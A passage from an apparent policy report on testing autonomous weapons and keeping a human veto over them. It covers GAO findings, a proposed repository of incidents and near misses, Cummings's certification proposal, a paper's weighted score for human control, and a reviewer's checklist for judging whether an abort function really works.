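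This matters for the veto because some of the directive's retesting duties apply only "as directed by" the office. If a weapon is not on the oversight list, its armed service must still test it, but the independent office does not have to evaluate the result. GAO also asked whether Congress should explicitly require the office to oversee fast-track programmes, which the military might well use to acquire a cheap drone.

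Outsiders can now check less for themselves. *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (Terrill, 2026) reports that the office took all its public reports off its website, and that Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross demanded an explanation in August 2026. The negotiated defence bill of 8 December has a section on the availability of the office's annual reports, which may address the removal.

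Involving testers earlier would help whatever the office's size, because nobody can test a receiver that the designers left out. In a separate review, GAO recommended including testers when planning purchases, testing in repeated rounds and asking users for their views throughout. The department fully accepted seven of GAO's 13 recommendations.

### The proposed incident repository

The Senate committee's draft of the defence bill would also create a repository of system failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. This could reveal failures too rare to show up in small trials. If 50 units each see one munition ignore a stop order in a year, each may dismiss it as a fluke, but 50 reports involving the same software version would be hard to explain by chance.

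Near misses would be the most valuable entries, if units report them honestly. A stop order that arrived too late should count even if the munition missed. The repository would also need the total number of stop orders, since ten failures in 20 orders is a much higher failure rate than ten in 20,000.

It is unclear whether the proposal survived in the text that the Senate Armed Services Committee released in December. The House version has a section on a "test and evaluation repository", but this seems to be something else, because an earlier House Armed Services Committee draft used the same heading for a catalogue of laboratories and other test sites. Basumallik and colleagues report that both chambers' drafts included provisions on reporting AI incidents within the department, so some form of incident reporting may still become law.

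### Certifying the weapon instead

Missy Cummings, who doubts last-moment human control, would focus testing on the weapon. In her article for Technology and Society, she proposes requiring manufacturers and the military to certify that the weapon can identify targets that people have approved in advance. If the targets are moving or unexpected, the weapon would have to identify them significantly better than people do in similar circumstances. She would also end the legal protection that shields American manufacturers from claims over battlefield accidents.

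Her best example is the Tomahawk cruise missile, which compares the ground with stored images and can hit a mapped building from over 1,000 miles away more accurately than a pilot. By her account, such weapons make mistakes only when a person picks the wrong target or enters it incorrectly. If so, a veto in the last seconds would depend on someone under stress noticing an error that a planning team had missed for days.

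The invented trial results can illustrate the strength of her case, since they make the veto seem less worthwhile as the weapon improves. If a weapon attacks wrongly in 20 of 1,000 engagements (2%), the crew's veto prevents 13 of those attacks and wrongly stops 49 of the 980 correct ones, or about four correct attacks for each wrong one prevented. If certification forces the makers to reduce the error rate to 0.2%, the same crew prevents 1.3 wrong attacks and still stops about 50 correct ones, or about 38 for each wrong one prevented.

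But that error rate holds only while wartime conditions resemble those in the tests. Cummings herself accepts that engineers cannot confidently predict how these systems will perform, "especially in unforeseen conditions". Software has improved since 2019, but successful trials of target recognition, like successful trials of a stop button, still reveal little about untried conditions. If a fault raises the error rate to 20% for one night, the certificate will still show 0.2%. In every 1,000 attacks that night, the same crew would prevent 130 wrong ones and stop 40 correct ones.

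This reply assumes that the crew can recognise a wrong target when the machine can't. The Patriot crews in 2003 could not, because the gaps that misled the system also misled them. A veto protects well against the unforeseen only if the operator has information that the weapon lacks, such as a pilot's voice on another radio or a list of civilian flights.

Certification and a veto therefore serve different purposes, and certifying a weapon is a poor reason to remove its abort function. Cummings's standard would also require testing people, since nobody can show that a weapon is better than humans without measuring human performance.

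### Scoring human control

Some researchers would like to reduce human control to one number. One attempt, *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms*, covers cyber weapons, which the US directive excludes. It scores a system from 0 to 1 on five things, then takes a weighted average:

| Component | Weight | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Override | 0.30 | Can someone abort? |
| Understand | 0.25 | Does the state know how the system behaves? |
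| Predict | 0.25 | Could it list the targets in advance? |
| Time | 0.10 | How long is there to intervene? |
| Audit | 0.10 | Can outsiders review the records? |

The researchers chose all five weights by judgement. They gave override the largest, 0.30, because the EU's AI Act and the ICRC emphasise the ability to stop a system. They also cite a study in which panels of experts valued human oversight, which supports including override but not the specific figure. They found no published survey of experts that would supply the weights, and have designed one but not carried it out.

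The pass mark also depends on judgements about how likely the target is to be civilian and about the lowest acceptable ratio of military advantage to harm. The paper sets this ratio at 15, a figure no court has adopted. If the target has an 85% chance of being civilian, the pass mark is 0.875.

A system with full marks for everything except override, where it gets 0.60, scores 0.88 overall and passes. The paper acknowledges this in a footnote. By the same arithmetic, a system that leaves no time to intervene but is otherwise perfect scores 0.90. The paper's remedy is to also require a minimum score for each component. Both systems would fail that check, but once it is in place, the average adds little.

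The scores were more reliable for rejecting systems than for approving them. All 11 real cyber operations scored between 0.19 and 0.66, well below the pass mark, and changing the weights would not make any of them pass. An imaginary, well-governed defensive system scored 0.91. Three copies of a language model then rescored the cases and gave every real operation a lower score, but they also gave the imaginary system a failing score of 0.80 to 0.82. The copies agreed closely, but this is weak evidence that human experts would agree, because copies of one model probably share biases.

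A commander would learn more from a trial's five measurements, each with its own pass mark, than from an overall score. The overall score may still help the commander decide which of 50 systems to inspect first.

### A reviewer's checklist

A reviewer with only an hour should ask the crew on shift to stop a simulated attack that the reviewer has chosen, without notice. With more time, these are the things to ask for:

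| Evidence to ask for | Answers that suggest the veto exists only on paper |
|---|---|
| Time from the first visible sign of an error until the weapon stops | Only an average, or a clock that starts when the operator presses the button |
| Wrong engagements in trials, and the share that crews stopped | The trials contained none, or crews knew when to expect them |
| Correct engagements that crews wrongly stopped | Nobody counted |
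| Number of trials in each condition | A single total, mostly with a clear link and one target |
| Every stop order that failed, with the cause | "There were none", after a few dozen trials |
| Comparison of the display with the weapon's real state | The weapon's own acknowledgement is the only proof that it stopped |
| Software versions in the trial and in service | They differ, and nobody has checked whether the change affects the stop function |
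| The post that may stop an attack, and its deputy | Members of the crew give different names, or nobody can reach the person |
| The pass mark, and the date when someone set it | There is none, or it is later than the results |
| Who evaluated the trial | Only the manufacturer or the unit that wants the weapon |
| Reports of failures and near misses | Years of use without a single report |
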